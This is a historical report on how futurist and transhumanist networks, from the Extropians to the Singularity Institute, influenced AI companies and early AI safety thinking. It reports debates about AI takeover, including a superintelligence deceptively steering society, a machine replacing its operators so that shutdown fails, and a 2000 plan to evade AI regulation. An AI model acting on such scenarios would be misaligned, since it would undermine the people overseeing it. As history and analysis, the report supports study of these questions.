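# How futurist and transhumanist networks shaped corporate AI agendas and early AI safety, 1988 to 2026

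## What influence means here and what evidence can show it

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word in 1957, but the movement took shape only in 1980s California, as the anthropologist Farman recounts in *Transhumanism* (2022). It drew in space enthusiasts, computer scientists and followers of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. From the end of that decade, some of these people, along with others who shared only part of their outlook, discussed machines more intelligent than any person, at first mainly as a hope and later also as a danger. Members of the circle and some of their donors founded, funded or advised the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They also started the first organisations devoted to AI safety,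 the field that grew from concern about losing control of advanced AI. People still dispute how far these ties determined what the companies set out to build and which dangers they took seriously.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Definitions differ, mostly over how many tasks count and how well the AI must do them, so two people who both say AGI is near may be predicting different things. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

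An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The second part of this definition has a transhumanist history. In the 2002 paper that made the term influential, the philosopher Nick Bostrom included the risk that human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a point that Farman finds paradoxical. People can fear extinction without wanting posthumanity, so using the term does not by itself show that someone is a transhumanist.

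The rationalists are a community that formed around the website LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. They try to reason more accurately by using probability theory and the psychology of bias, and superintelligence has long been one of their main topics. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money or a career. Some members fund malaria prevention, and others fund work on AI. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists usually argue that if far more people could live in the future than live now, even a small cut in the probability of extinction might outweigh large benefits today.

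Many people belong to several of these groups. Still, a donor who buys bed nets need be neither a longtermist nor a transhumanist, and it would be a mistake to read one membership off another. (Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres disagree: they treat these and other outlooks as one bundle, TESCREAL, which they say drives the race to AGI.)

### Four channels of influence

In this report, a network influenced a company if, without the network, the company would not have existed, would have pursued another goal, or would have worried about other risks or about the same ones later. A friendship between a founder and a futurist does not establish this, and neither does the fact that they agree.

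Money is the easiest channel of influence to trace and probably the easiest to overrate. A dated grant or investment proves a transfer, but showing influence requires knowing what the recipient would have done without it, including whether other backers were ready to step in and whether plans changed once the money arrived. Donors tend to pick people who already agree with them, so a match between their views and the recipient's is weak evidence of influence. But a small sum for a group that nobody else would fund may matter more than a much larger one ten years later.

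Introductions and jobs are a second channel of influence. The best evidence that an introduction mattered is a message written at the time, or matching accounts from both people, plus some reason to think they would not have met anyway. That last condition is hard to satisfy in a field as small as AI research was around 2010. For a job, the evidence is what the person did after being hired. A safety researcher had influence if they got a product release delayed, but not if they only wrote memos that nobody read.

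To show that a concept or term from the network influenced a company, the evidence has to include an early dated use inside the network, a path from there to the company (a citation, a reading list, an acknowledgement), and a decision that depended on the concept. Finding the same word in both places is not enough, because it can mean different things. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American policy documents that both aim at safe AI. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety covers harms that arise in ordinary use, including discrimination, and the remedies include independent audits. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed soon after Wang wrote, dealt chiefly with models that might cause mass casualties or great financial damage. A model could pass under either document and fail under the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object",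 a notion loose enough for groups with different aims to cooperate around it. A company that adopts the term may therefore have adopted the futurists' concern, the ordinary engineer's, or neither.

The remaining channel is public legitimacy, the standing that lets someone raise a subject without looking like a crank. The evidence for it is a change over time in who will speak and where, such as when an academic press accepts the book or a government minister repeats the phrase. But AI improved over the same years, which could also explain the change. If ministers began to talk about extinction after ChatGPT came out, they may have been persuaded more by the product than by two decades of advocacy.

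### Two ideas from the study of science and politics

Political scientists ran into similar problems when they asked whether scientific advisers change what governments do. Haas (1992) opened a journal issue on the question with *Introduction*, which defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a common practical project. In one of the issue's cases, governments faced a hypothesised threat to the ozone layer, which they could not see or assess themselves. Specialists framed the problem for them before negotiations began and identified particular policies to adopt.

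Haas was writing about states, but Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, argues that epistemic communities also influence non-state actors with decision-making power, which would include companies. The condition of "recognised expertise" is harder to apply here. An email list of enthusiasts may share values and causal beliefs for years and still not qualify if nobody outside it regards its members as experts.

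Haas describes the method for proving influence as "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the community's members, establishes their beliefs from early publications, speeches and interviews, and traces what they did and when. The researcher then names the credible alternatives that the community's influence closed off and tests other explanations for the decision, steps that popular histories usually skip. A strong study also compares organisations where the community was active with organisations where it was not, and looks at the years before and after. Such comparisons are difficult with AI companies because there are few of them, and they hire from one another and watch one another closely.

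His account gives two expectations that the AI case can test. Experts should matter most when decision makers face a new issue on which they have no settled view, and less when power is at stake. John Ikenberry's study of post-war economic planning, in the same journal issue, found that experts could agree only on matters outside political conflict. The commercial counterpart would be decisions that affect a great deal of revenue or a rival's lead.

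A sociotechnical imaginary is a group's or institution's shared picture of a desirable future, which guides what technology gets built. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009 in a comparison of the United States and South Korea, which had different policies for nuclear power even though the physics was the same. American officials pictured the state as a responsible regulator that had to contain a dangerous force, while South Korean officials pictured the atom as a means of national development.

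An epistemic community gives advice about causes and risks to people who are unsure what to do, whereas an imaginary makes people want to build something in the first place. A futurist network could do either, but evidence that it did one doesn't show that it did the other.

### The records and their gaps

Mailing-list archives show what people argued before they had companies or reputations to protect. They leave out private conversations and the silent readers who may have mattered most. Some early posts are also missing. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) collects old posts from the email list of the Extropians, a mostly libertarian transhumanist group, and reports that subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. This is an insider's history, since lukeprog is Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, the non-profit that Yudkowsky had co-founded.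 Muehlhauser wrote that the private period ended in 1998, but when a reader pointed out that the public archive also held posts from 1996 and 1997, he replied that he had probably got the year wrong. The list began in 1991, so outsiders can hardly check its first several years.

Tax filings and grant databases give exact sums and dates, but they are incomplete. Most US charities may withhold their donors' names from the public copy of a return, and a funder's database leaves out personal gifts, investments in companies and rejected applications. Court exhibits can show what people wrote while they were making a decision. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, revealed emails that the founders sent one another while they were still deciding how to structure the company. But each side's lawyers choose exhibits that help their case, and the exhibits may leave out topics irrelevant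 to the claim.

Interviews can recover motives and conversations that nobody wrote down, but hindsight distorts them, especially when the speaker has since become rich or fallen out with other people in the story. Ethnographers avoid some of this by spending long periods among the people they study and recording what those people do as well as how they explain it. However, Farman counts only a handful of sustained anthropological studies of transhumanism. The ones he describes cover such subjects as cryonics, Mormon transhumanists and Russian transhumanists, and none is set in an AI company.

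Finally, researchers can map who wrote papers with whom and who funded whom. These maps reveal patterns that no single participant could see, such as which few people connect otherwise separate groups. But a link between two names doesn't show what passed between them, and co-authors can disagree about nearly everything outside the paper. Haas cites a warning from Diana Crane's research on international scientific groups, where members' shared causal beliefs did more to determine outcomes than the channels they worked through. Researchers therefore need to read documents alongside a network map.

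### Machine intelligence before the transhumanist organisations

All of this evidence has to be compared with what AI researchers already thought. If they already wanted general machine intelligence, and some already feared it, then finding either attitude in a company founded in 2010 or 2015 is not by itself evidence of transhumanist influence.

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and called for people to destroy them. Alan Turing, a leading computer scientist, also discussed machines taking over in two talks for BBC radio in 1951. In one, he said that people might be able to keep a thinking machine subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that the species would still feel humbled. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would probably arrive within a thousand years. In the other, which lukeprog lists as an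 early argument for rapid machine takeover, Turing said that once machine thinking had started, machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Some historians think he was joking, while others think he was satirizing intellectuals who believed their own work was safe from machines.

Four years later, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) became the founding document for this ambition. It proposed a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that a machine can in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, given a precise enough description. Its topics included language, neural networks, creativity and self-improvement, which it expected of any truly intelligent machine. It did not discuss dangers. Two of its four authors worked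 for companies, Nathaniel Rochester at IBM and Claude Shannon at Bell Laboratories, so people in industry helped set the general goal from the beginning.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the most careful of the early warnings in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He started with programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it, which Wiener took to mean that its maker no longer had fully effective control over it. He also warned that a machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after the damage is done, so even those who know how to switch it off may not realize in time that they should.

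His third point was that the goal people give a machine may not match what they want. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles no one will buy. A machine trained on war games might win on points but lose the nation if its rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere once the machine is running, they need to make sure beforehand that its goal is the one they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it". Wang reads him as suggesting that capable machines may question human control and seek to reverse it. Wiener does compare the machine to a clever slave who dominates a duller master, but most of the essay is about machines that do exactly as instructed.

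Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had taught a computer to play checkers, drew the opposite lesson from the same kind of program. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's view to the business readers of *Fortune*. Samuel said the machine won by memory, accuracy and speed, using detailed but unimaginative analysis. He held that people could build cleverer machines only by understanding intelligence better, and that their control would grow with their understanding. This argument fails if people can make a capable machine without understanding how it works. Samuel granted a possible exception for an artificial brain as complex as the human one, which he thought highly unlikely. Burck also reported the optimists' forecasts, so American executives could read both views in 1964. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon expected a program that could do practically everything a human brain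 does. Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years.

The argument that later futurists cited most came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This last step assumes that each round of design does not become so much harder that progress stalls. The first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it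 was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (the full passage is in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*). A web page of his sayings, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, leaves out that condition, so the sentence sounds like plain good news. The same page has his forecast that the machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century.

When Wiener and Good were writing, futurists seem to have borrowed more from computing than computing did from them. The word transhumanism was already in print, but Huxley's essay was about inner and spiritual development, according to Farman. Robert Ettinger's cryonics book of the mid-1960s discussed intelligent robots and the survival of human minds in machines, but Ettinger took up ideas from cybernetics and science fiction.

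Evidence of transhumanist influence therefore has to be more specific than a wish for general machine intelligence or a fear of losing control of it. It might be a particular definition, a forecast, a donor, or a safety plan with a traceable author. It might also be an organisation, since the early warnings came from individuals who mostly had other work. In a 1970 paper that lukeprog quotes, Good argued that switching off the power would not be a reliable safeguard, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and he proposed that someone start an association to do so.

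## 1988 to 1999: What the Extropians and their allies argued about AI

The groups that took up superintelligence from the late 1980s had mostly formed for other reasons. Some members hoped to build things atom by atom, some hoped to live forever, and many wanted a much smaller state. AI interested them because it might bring all of this sooner, though a few also thought it might kill everyone.

### Three organisations, many of the same people

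In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people would one day build molecular machines that put atoms in place one by one. He called this nanotechnology, and that year he and Christine Peterson helped found the Foresight Institute in California to prepare for it. The book includes a chapter on thinking machines and a foreword by Minsky. In 1992, a columnist for the chip-industry publication *Microprocessor Report* made fun of a nanotechnology meeting at which someone proposed guitars that would rearrange their internal structure for every song.

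The Extropians began with a magazine, *Extropy*, which Max O'Connor and Tom W. Bell started in 1988 as students at the University of Southern California. O'Connor, a British philosopher and cryonics advocate, later renamed himself Max More. The political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier trace his politics to Nietzsche, Hayek and Ayn Rand in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024). He held that the free market coordinates people better than anything else, and he objected even to libertarian parties. The Extropy Institute hosted the group's email list. *The Subculture*, a later account of the group, dates the institute to 1990 and names the futurist FM-2030 as its third founder. In 1995, The Observer introduced the Extropians to British readers as people who wanted to forget "eco panic, limits to growth, death even".

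The two circles shared writers. Neural's *Extropy n.2* lists articles in a 1993 issue by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the programmer Hal Finney and J. Storrs Hall, who wrote on nanocomputers. The issue also carried an interview with Mark Miller, who had published with Drexler on markets. In 1998 a group of Extropians that included Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. According to Bell and Taillandier, the group wanted academic respectability and room for political views other than libertarianism.

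Widely circulated lists of famous Extropians include more people than the record supports. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* repeats a list from Wikipedia that includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson certainly took part, since many of their messages survive. Searches of the public archive have found no messages signed by Minsky or Kurzweil, though a search can miss messages and the first several years are not public. Other members did discuss both men. J. R. Molloy (2001), for example, passed on an interview with Minsky, and the Extropy Institute's *Support our future* later billed Kurzweil as a keynote speaker at an online summit. Both men could also reach an audience without the list. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, published in *Scientific American*, Minsky (1994) wrote that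 people would eventually use nanotechnology to replace their brains entirely.

### Could the police stop a malicious AI?

In August and September 1996, members argued about the dangers of superintelligence under the subject line *Thinking about the future*. More wrote that people might be at risk while superintelligences occupied the computer networks everyone relied on. He argued that these systems could extort people on a huge scale even without robot bodies, so researchers should pay attention to the values they built in. Anders Sandberg (1996) agreed, but thought such values might be hard to code and liked the idea of raising an AI somewhat like a child.

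Hanson (1996) replied that More attributed too much to values and too little to institutions. He wrote that the United States and Mexico are usually at peace because of deterrence, law and mutual dependence, and that this has little to do with how much Americans value Mexican lives. He argued that the same forces would restrain AIs if people did not enslave them and let them own property and form alliances. His one fear was an AI that could do a person's job better for less pay. A few days later, he wrote that if an AI turned violent, "we would hunt it down and kill it".

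Bostrom (1996) thought this would work only against a modest AI, which people could switch off in its laboratory. He asked the list to imagine a machine a million times faster than a human brain. It might steer a society towards disaster through suggestions that each seemed reasonable, while appearing decent itself. If there were only one such machine and it were malicious, he wrote, it could probably annihilate humanity within decades. Hanson replied the same day. He agreed that people would be at the mercy of one mean AI if the rest of the world were far behind. But he did not expect any AI to be far ahead of the others, and he thought AIs of similar strength could police one another.

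The two men agreed about what a lone superintelligence could do but disagreed about whether one machine could get far ahead of the others. Bostrom argued that one might, through the kind of self-improvement that Good had called an intelligence explosion. An improving AI with access to a nanotechnology laboratory might win before anyone else knew there was a contest. He also doubted that several AIs would be safer than one, because later machines would probably descend from the first and inherit its values. The first might be bad because of a programming accident, or because intelligent beings converge on some moral truth that is unfavourable to people. A bad group might also have built it "for military or commercial purposes", and success would make that group even more powerful.

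Others in the thread disagreed about whether a superintelligence would need malice to destroy humanity. Dan Clemmensen (1996) argued that it would probably do so as a side effect unless it had the active goal of preserving humanity, and he was trying to work out what transhumanists could do to make that goal more likely. Eric Watt Forste (1996) replied that nearly every project a superintelligence might care about would go better with human cooperation, so its other aims would outweigh any desire to destroy. This reply partly addresses the fear of malice but is weaker against Clemmensen's argument, because cooperation is worth having only while people have something the machine cannot get more easily by itself.

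### The 1998 debate on Vinge's Singularity

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea of runaway machine intelligence its popular name, the Singularity, in a 1993 essay. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He chose the name because he thought nobody living before the Singularity could foresee what would follow it. He emphasized AI as the route to superhuman intelligence, but also considered computer networks that might become intelligent themselves, close links between people and machines, and biological enhancement.

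In 1998 Hanson invited comments on the essay from people on and off the list. Some were fairly relaxed. The novelist David Brin (1998), in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, hoped that godlike descendants would think people had been "pretty good for souped-up cavemen". Members of the list discussed the subject that September, and Hanson's selection of fifteen posts (1998) preserves the main arguments.

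Hanson thought the nearest thing to a coherent case for explosive growth was in "Staring into the Singularity", a web essay by Yudkowsky, who had just turned 19. The essay starts from the observation that computer speed doubles about every two years with humans doing the research. If computers as capable as people took over the research, the first doubling would still take two years. The computers would then run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite.

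If C is computing speed, ordinary progress follows dC/dt = kC, where k depends on how fast the researchers think. If the researchers run on the computers, k grows along with C and the equation becomes dC/dt = kC². Its solution reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

Hanson objected that research had never worked like this. If the input was the whole of humanity, progress should have sped up as the population grew, yet it had tripled since 1930 and hardware doubling times had not shortened to match. If the input was the people working on hardware, their numbers had grown over half a century without a proportional effect on doubling times, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He added that no one would expect twice as many engineers next year to halve the doubling time. He also objected that Vinge seemed to tie progress to processor speed. Economic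 growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and it had not sped up much in the century when computers got faster.

These objections weaken the four-year figure more than the general idea. If extra research speed helps less than proportionally, so that dC/dt = kC^(1+a) for some small positive a, the solution still reaches infinity, only later. Growth avoids a runaway only if improvements get harder to find at least as fast as the researchers get better at finding them, or if physical limits intervene. Damien Sullivan, another poster, came closer to making that objection. He pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and that this feedback loop had produced steady exponential growth. He saw no reason why the next step should be explosive.

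In his reply, Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was not a plausible forecast and said he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback. He based his real case on nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, better thinking rather than faster thinking. Hanson had already complained that nobody could assess a claim about "quality" without knowing how it scaled. Yudkowsky did not supply a measure and instead offered his own confidence. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

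In a message that Hanson forwarded, Vinge reduced his claim to two points: superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for some years, and what followed would be harder to understand than earlier advances. If he had to bet, he would rank a "very hard takeoff" as the most likely outcome. He ranked no Singularity second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Hanson answered, "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge had a specific theory, and now concluded that Vinge just meant big changes would come with superhumans.

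Hanson himself took large changes seriously. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), published in *Extropy* four years earlier, had worked through a world in which people copy their minds into computers before anyone builds a human-level AI. Copies are cheap, so wages fall, total wealth rises, and Darwinian selection acts on human values again. He wanted the others to provide a mechanism that he could check in the same way. Yudkowsky made fun of everyone, himself included, in a mock-biblical post in which each speaker sees the Singularity through his own profession and "the whole truth was known to none". By Haas's definition, the list of 1998 was not yet an epistemic community. Its members shared many values and projects, but they had not agreed on an answer to the most important causal question or on a way to test one.

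### Whether to hurry

Hanson's selection is mostly about speed and predictability and hardly mentions danger. The subject came up again in December 1998, when Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed about what a superintelligence should value and how soon people should build one. Yudkowsky had argued that nobody knew what was objectively moral, so the best course was to create minds that could find out. Bostrom (1998) answered that people already know some moral truths, such as that torturing the innocent for fun is wrong. He also argued that people should wait a year if doing so would greatly improve everyone's chances of surviving the Singularity.

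Bostrom also wanted to build moral drives into the machine, linked to a moral system that valued human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that programmers might define "human" badly and trap people forever in a life they could neither change nor leave. Any mistake in the starting values could grow as the machine did, so he wanted it to look for correct answers instead of keeping to a list of values. He wrote that it would even be immoral to make sure that superintelligences were kind to people.

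Bostrom (1998) replied that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by their moral terms. He thought the difficulty was giving it a strong desire to act accordingly. He suggested safeguards, including a clause that let people overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. If they got the values wrong, he wrote, "then possibly we're fucked." He hoped to write a paper over Christmas on how to control a superintelligence.

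Yudkowsky and Bostrom both saw that early design mistakes could be fatal. Yudkowsky's solution would work only if there was a moral truth that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover and obey. Bostrom had already questioned whether a machine would obey such a truth, since some very intelligent people are wicked.

By March 1999 Yudkowsky had a more practical reason to hurry. In a message quoted by den Otter (1999), he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of "making it". He expected a war with nanotechnology before 2015 and thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI, so he was not going to be "picky" about what kind of Singularity he got. Den Otter thought Yudkowsky had the risks backwards, because nanotechnology in human hands was far less dangerous than minds beyond human understanding. He would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become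 superhuman himself. Others saw no threat. Bostrom (1999) quotes and questions Billy Brown's statement that he could not imagine a superintelligence caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms.

A year later Yudkowsky told den Otter that there was a significant chance AIs would wipe people out, but that facing this risk sooner left less time for something else to wipe them out first. lukeprog's timeline lists Moravec as an early source, in 1988, for the view that people may need to rush towards a dangerous AI to escape other dangers. The strength of this argument depends entirely on estimates of the competing risks, and Yudkowsky's estimates were guesses. He still held this view when he co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Yudkowsky, More and Sandberg have continued the argument ever since, most recently in an online debate that Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026)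 covers.

### Who makes history

Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, finds three pictures of the future in mainly American sources from the 1960s onward that differ over who or what brings the future about. In the Promethean picture, which goes with cryonics, individuals create the future by remaking themselves with technology, and they accept no limit on their liberty. In the spontaneous picture, which goes with nanotechnology, nobody is in charge and the market organizes scattered knowledge. In the scalar picture, which deals with superintelligence, change comes from rationally adding up everyone's interests over the long term. Taillandier treats all three as versions of post-war liberalism.

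The list's arguments about AI draw on all of them. Den Otter is a fairly pure Promethean, since he would accept only a Singularity in which he himself became superhuman. Hanson relied on property, law and competition to restrain AIs, and when Clemmensen wondered how to make a superintelligence benevolent, Forste recommended Hayek's later works. More told the Ottawa Citizen in 1995 that research on self-organisation pointed towards "a system without people in the middle". Bostrom's case for waiting a year is scalar, since it weighs the survival of everyone alive against a small delay. Yudkowsky's position in 1998 is harder to place, because he wanted to hand the decision to a machine that would discover what was right, regardless of people's interests.

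The difference matters for AI safety because someone who trusts spontaneous order will look for rules under which many AIs can compete, while someone with the scalar picture will want to get the first powerful AI right and may want others to hold back in the meantime. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* (2021), Taillandier's other article of that year, distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative visions, and includes among them the aim of reducing existential risk to preserve intelligence and civilisation. This concern was already present in the 1996 thread, when the libertarians set the tone.

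Farman's history of the movement begins in 1980s California, but Bell and Taillandier trace its ideas back to Britain after the First World War. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal wanted to remake the human body and settle space, and both thought capitalism had to end first. Huxley, the first head of UNESCO, placed similar hopes in international institutions in the 1950s. The centre of the movement later shifted to the United States, its politics to liberal and libertarian views, and much of its attention from biology to computers. The wish to go beyond human limits has therefore coexisted with Marxism, international bureaucracy and plans for private police forces, and by itself it predicts very little about what someone will want a company or a government to do. Bell and Taillandier do find that both the socialists and the liberals give a scientific or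 economic elite the job of identifying humanity's priorities.

### Readers in industry

The original archive has about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. Nobody knows how many more people subscribed without writing, or how many of them worked at technology companies. Some email addresses suggest where people worked. Charlie Stross (1998) replied to someone with an Ernst & Young address who had asked whether improving humans would matter once machines were more intelligent. Late that year Hal Finney passed on an item from someone at Microsoft about Kurzweil's new book, and found it "amazing to see these ideas beginning to enter the mainstream".

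In November 1996 members openly tried to recruit a technology founder, Marc Andreessen, who had co-founded Netscape and later became a leading venture capitalist. Gregory Sullivan (1996) posted a *Fortune* profile in which Andreessen said there was "no reason death should happen". Sullivan added that Andreessen was rich enough to fund nanotechnology research. Chris Hind (1996) suggested introducing him to the Extropians and asked whether anyone had his email address.

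Yudkowsky (1996) complained that actually doing something seemed foreign to the Extropians, and he wrote to Andreessen and copied the letter to their list. In it he put the Singularity at about 2025 and wrote that "human history ends in less than thirty years". Two days later he asked for help with a form letter for other outsiders. He thought the idea of the Singularity would spread faster than Extropian culture because it was "smaller, slimmer, less vulnerable" (quoted in Finney 1996). No reply from Andreessen has turned up in the archive. Andreessen's enthusiasm predated the letter, and *Fortune* linked it to a favourite science fiction novel, so any similar views he expressed later could not be credited to the Extropians.

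Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, is a clearer case of someone in industry changing his mind, and he did so without the list. Joy (2000) recalls a conversation in which Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Joy had previously dismissed such talk as science fiction, but this time it alarmed him because it came from an inventor whose record he respected.

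## 1997 to 2005: AGI gets a name and the Singularity Institute turns from speed to safety

By the 1990s most AI researchers built programs for single tasks, such as playing chess or diagnosing disease. Those who still wanted to build the general machine described in the Dartmouth proposal had no agreed name for it. Good had written of an "ultraintelligent machine" and Vinge of superhuman intelligence, while Kurzweil preferred "strong AI". The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence", the name that eventually became standard, is in a warning about war.

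### Two inventions of one term

Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, worried about how self-replicating factories would affect deterrence between states. A state one doubling behind would have roughly half its rival's forces, so each side would want to start the build-up first. He thought "artificial general intelligence" could cause much the same crisis even if nanotechnology never worked. People limit how fast a country can make weapons, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. Without them, a war machine "can be ordered into action without delay or resistance".

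Gubrud, who was at the University of Maryland, used AGI to mean systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do the thinking in essentially any phase of industry or war. These systems did not need to be conscious. He offered the work as a poster at a Foresight Institute conference and cited Drexler, Moravec and Vinge, so he had read the same books as the Extropians. But he wanted arms control with intrusive inspections and, eventually, a single global security system, which few Extropians would have welcomed.

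The term that companies use today has a different origin and goes back to Webmind, the start-up of Ben Goertzel, a former academic in mathematics, psychology and computer science. Goertzel believed that a global brain would emerge from the internet, and that a program able to read and understand what was online could trigger this. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), he recalls that he and five co-founders set out to create and sell "the world's first truly intelligent computer program". One co-founder's family provided seed money in early 1998, enough for about three months. To pay the bills, the founders planned to use parts of the unfinished program to predict the financial markets from the news.

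A *Wall Street Journal* column attracted money from wealthy readers, and venture capital followed. One venture capitalist pitched the company to others as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", since investors would either get very rich or be able to say they had been in on an interesting swindle. At one point the company had 130 staff, including 60 in Brazil under Cassio Pennachin, who had answered a job advertisement at 21 and offered to work a month for free. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also worked there.

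Webmind's design consisted of many small programs, called agents, that looked for patterns in one another. Some performed logical inference, some found loose associations, and others evolved new concepts through a process modelled on natural selection. In early 2001 the team finished version 0.5, the first to combine all the parts. It had hundreds of interdependent settings and ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to start teaching it. By then the dot-com crash had hit the company's customers. An overseas media company withdrew its investment after eight months of negotiation, part of the next funding round also fell through, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001.

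A week later Goertzel described the thinking machine as three-quarters finished. Nobody could have known that, because the system had been too slow for the team to test whether it could learn. His account is more reliable on funding. The goal came from futurist thinking about the global brain, but he said most of the investors did not understand the project and backed it because it was the middle of the internet bubble. The product the team could sell was software for sorting documents into categories. Goertzel later wished he had secured five years of funding at the start, which would have required backers who wanted the thinking machine itself.

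In about 2002 Goertzel and Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that its working title was "Real AI", which he thought would annoy everyone else in the field. He asked friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Legg and Peter Voss, another AI developer in the discussion, liked its echo of the g factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel did not love the phrase but preferred it to "strong AI", partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed rude to the people who had built the chess champion Deep Blue.

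*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a draft chapter for the book, gives the book's title as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence", so the working title included both names. Springer published the book in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel misremembers the date as 2005.

Many accounts date the term AGI too late. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* credits Goertzel with popularising it in 2007 at Legg's suggestion, but omits both Gubrud's 1997 paper and the five years in which the editors and their contributors were already using the term. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), a critical study of how companies promote AGI, places its conception in the twenty-first century. But it would be wrong to trace today's usage to Gubrud, because the phrase seems to have been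 invented again independently. Goertzel says he heard about Gubrud's paper only some years after adopting the term, and no evidence has turned up that Legg had read it.

Gubrud and Goertzel also meant somewhat different things by AGI. Gubrud defined it by the work it could take over. Goertzel's "Real AI", described in *The Webmind AI Engine* (2001), also required self-awareness and autonomy, so a machine could run every factory and army in the world without meeting his standard. Goertzel later conceded that no real system would ever be totally general.

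### The Singularity Institute's first plan

In 1970 Good had called for an association to discuss safeguards for an ultraintelligent machine, but the Singularity Institute did not begin as one. In September 1998 Yudkowsky had posted a half-finished design for a self-improving AI to the Extropians' list. One of its alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps" (Yudkowsky, 1998). By the following June, he was telling the list that building such an AI was his life's goal.

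On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky announced a strategy for doing it, with a target date of 2010. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) started from the race he had been describing for a year: "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." He proposed to win by building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than people but can redesign itself repeatedly, each time using the intelligence it has gained. It would continue until it reached the level "where it can decide what to do next".

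Yudkowsky thought writing such a program would take more than a small team. He wanted volunteers to develop the core software in the open, as they had with Linux, and companies to build an industry on it. The first product would be deliberately mundane, an AI that helped programmers find bugs and so made software cheaper. Profits would attract more developers and computing power, and a non-profit would pay for the final stage, when someone would rent a supercomputer and run what he called the Last Program.

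In the plan, Yudkowsky also expected to depend on a few large donors and hoped the Singularity would become a popular cause among Silicon Valley millionaires. He wanted "no interference from politicians" and wrote that supporters should be ready to oppose AI regulation, or to evade it if it passed. If American laws became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

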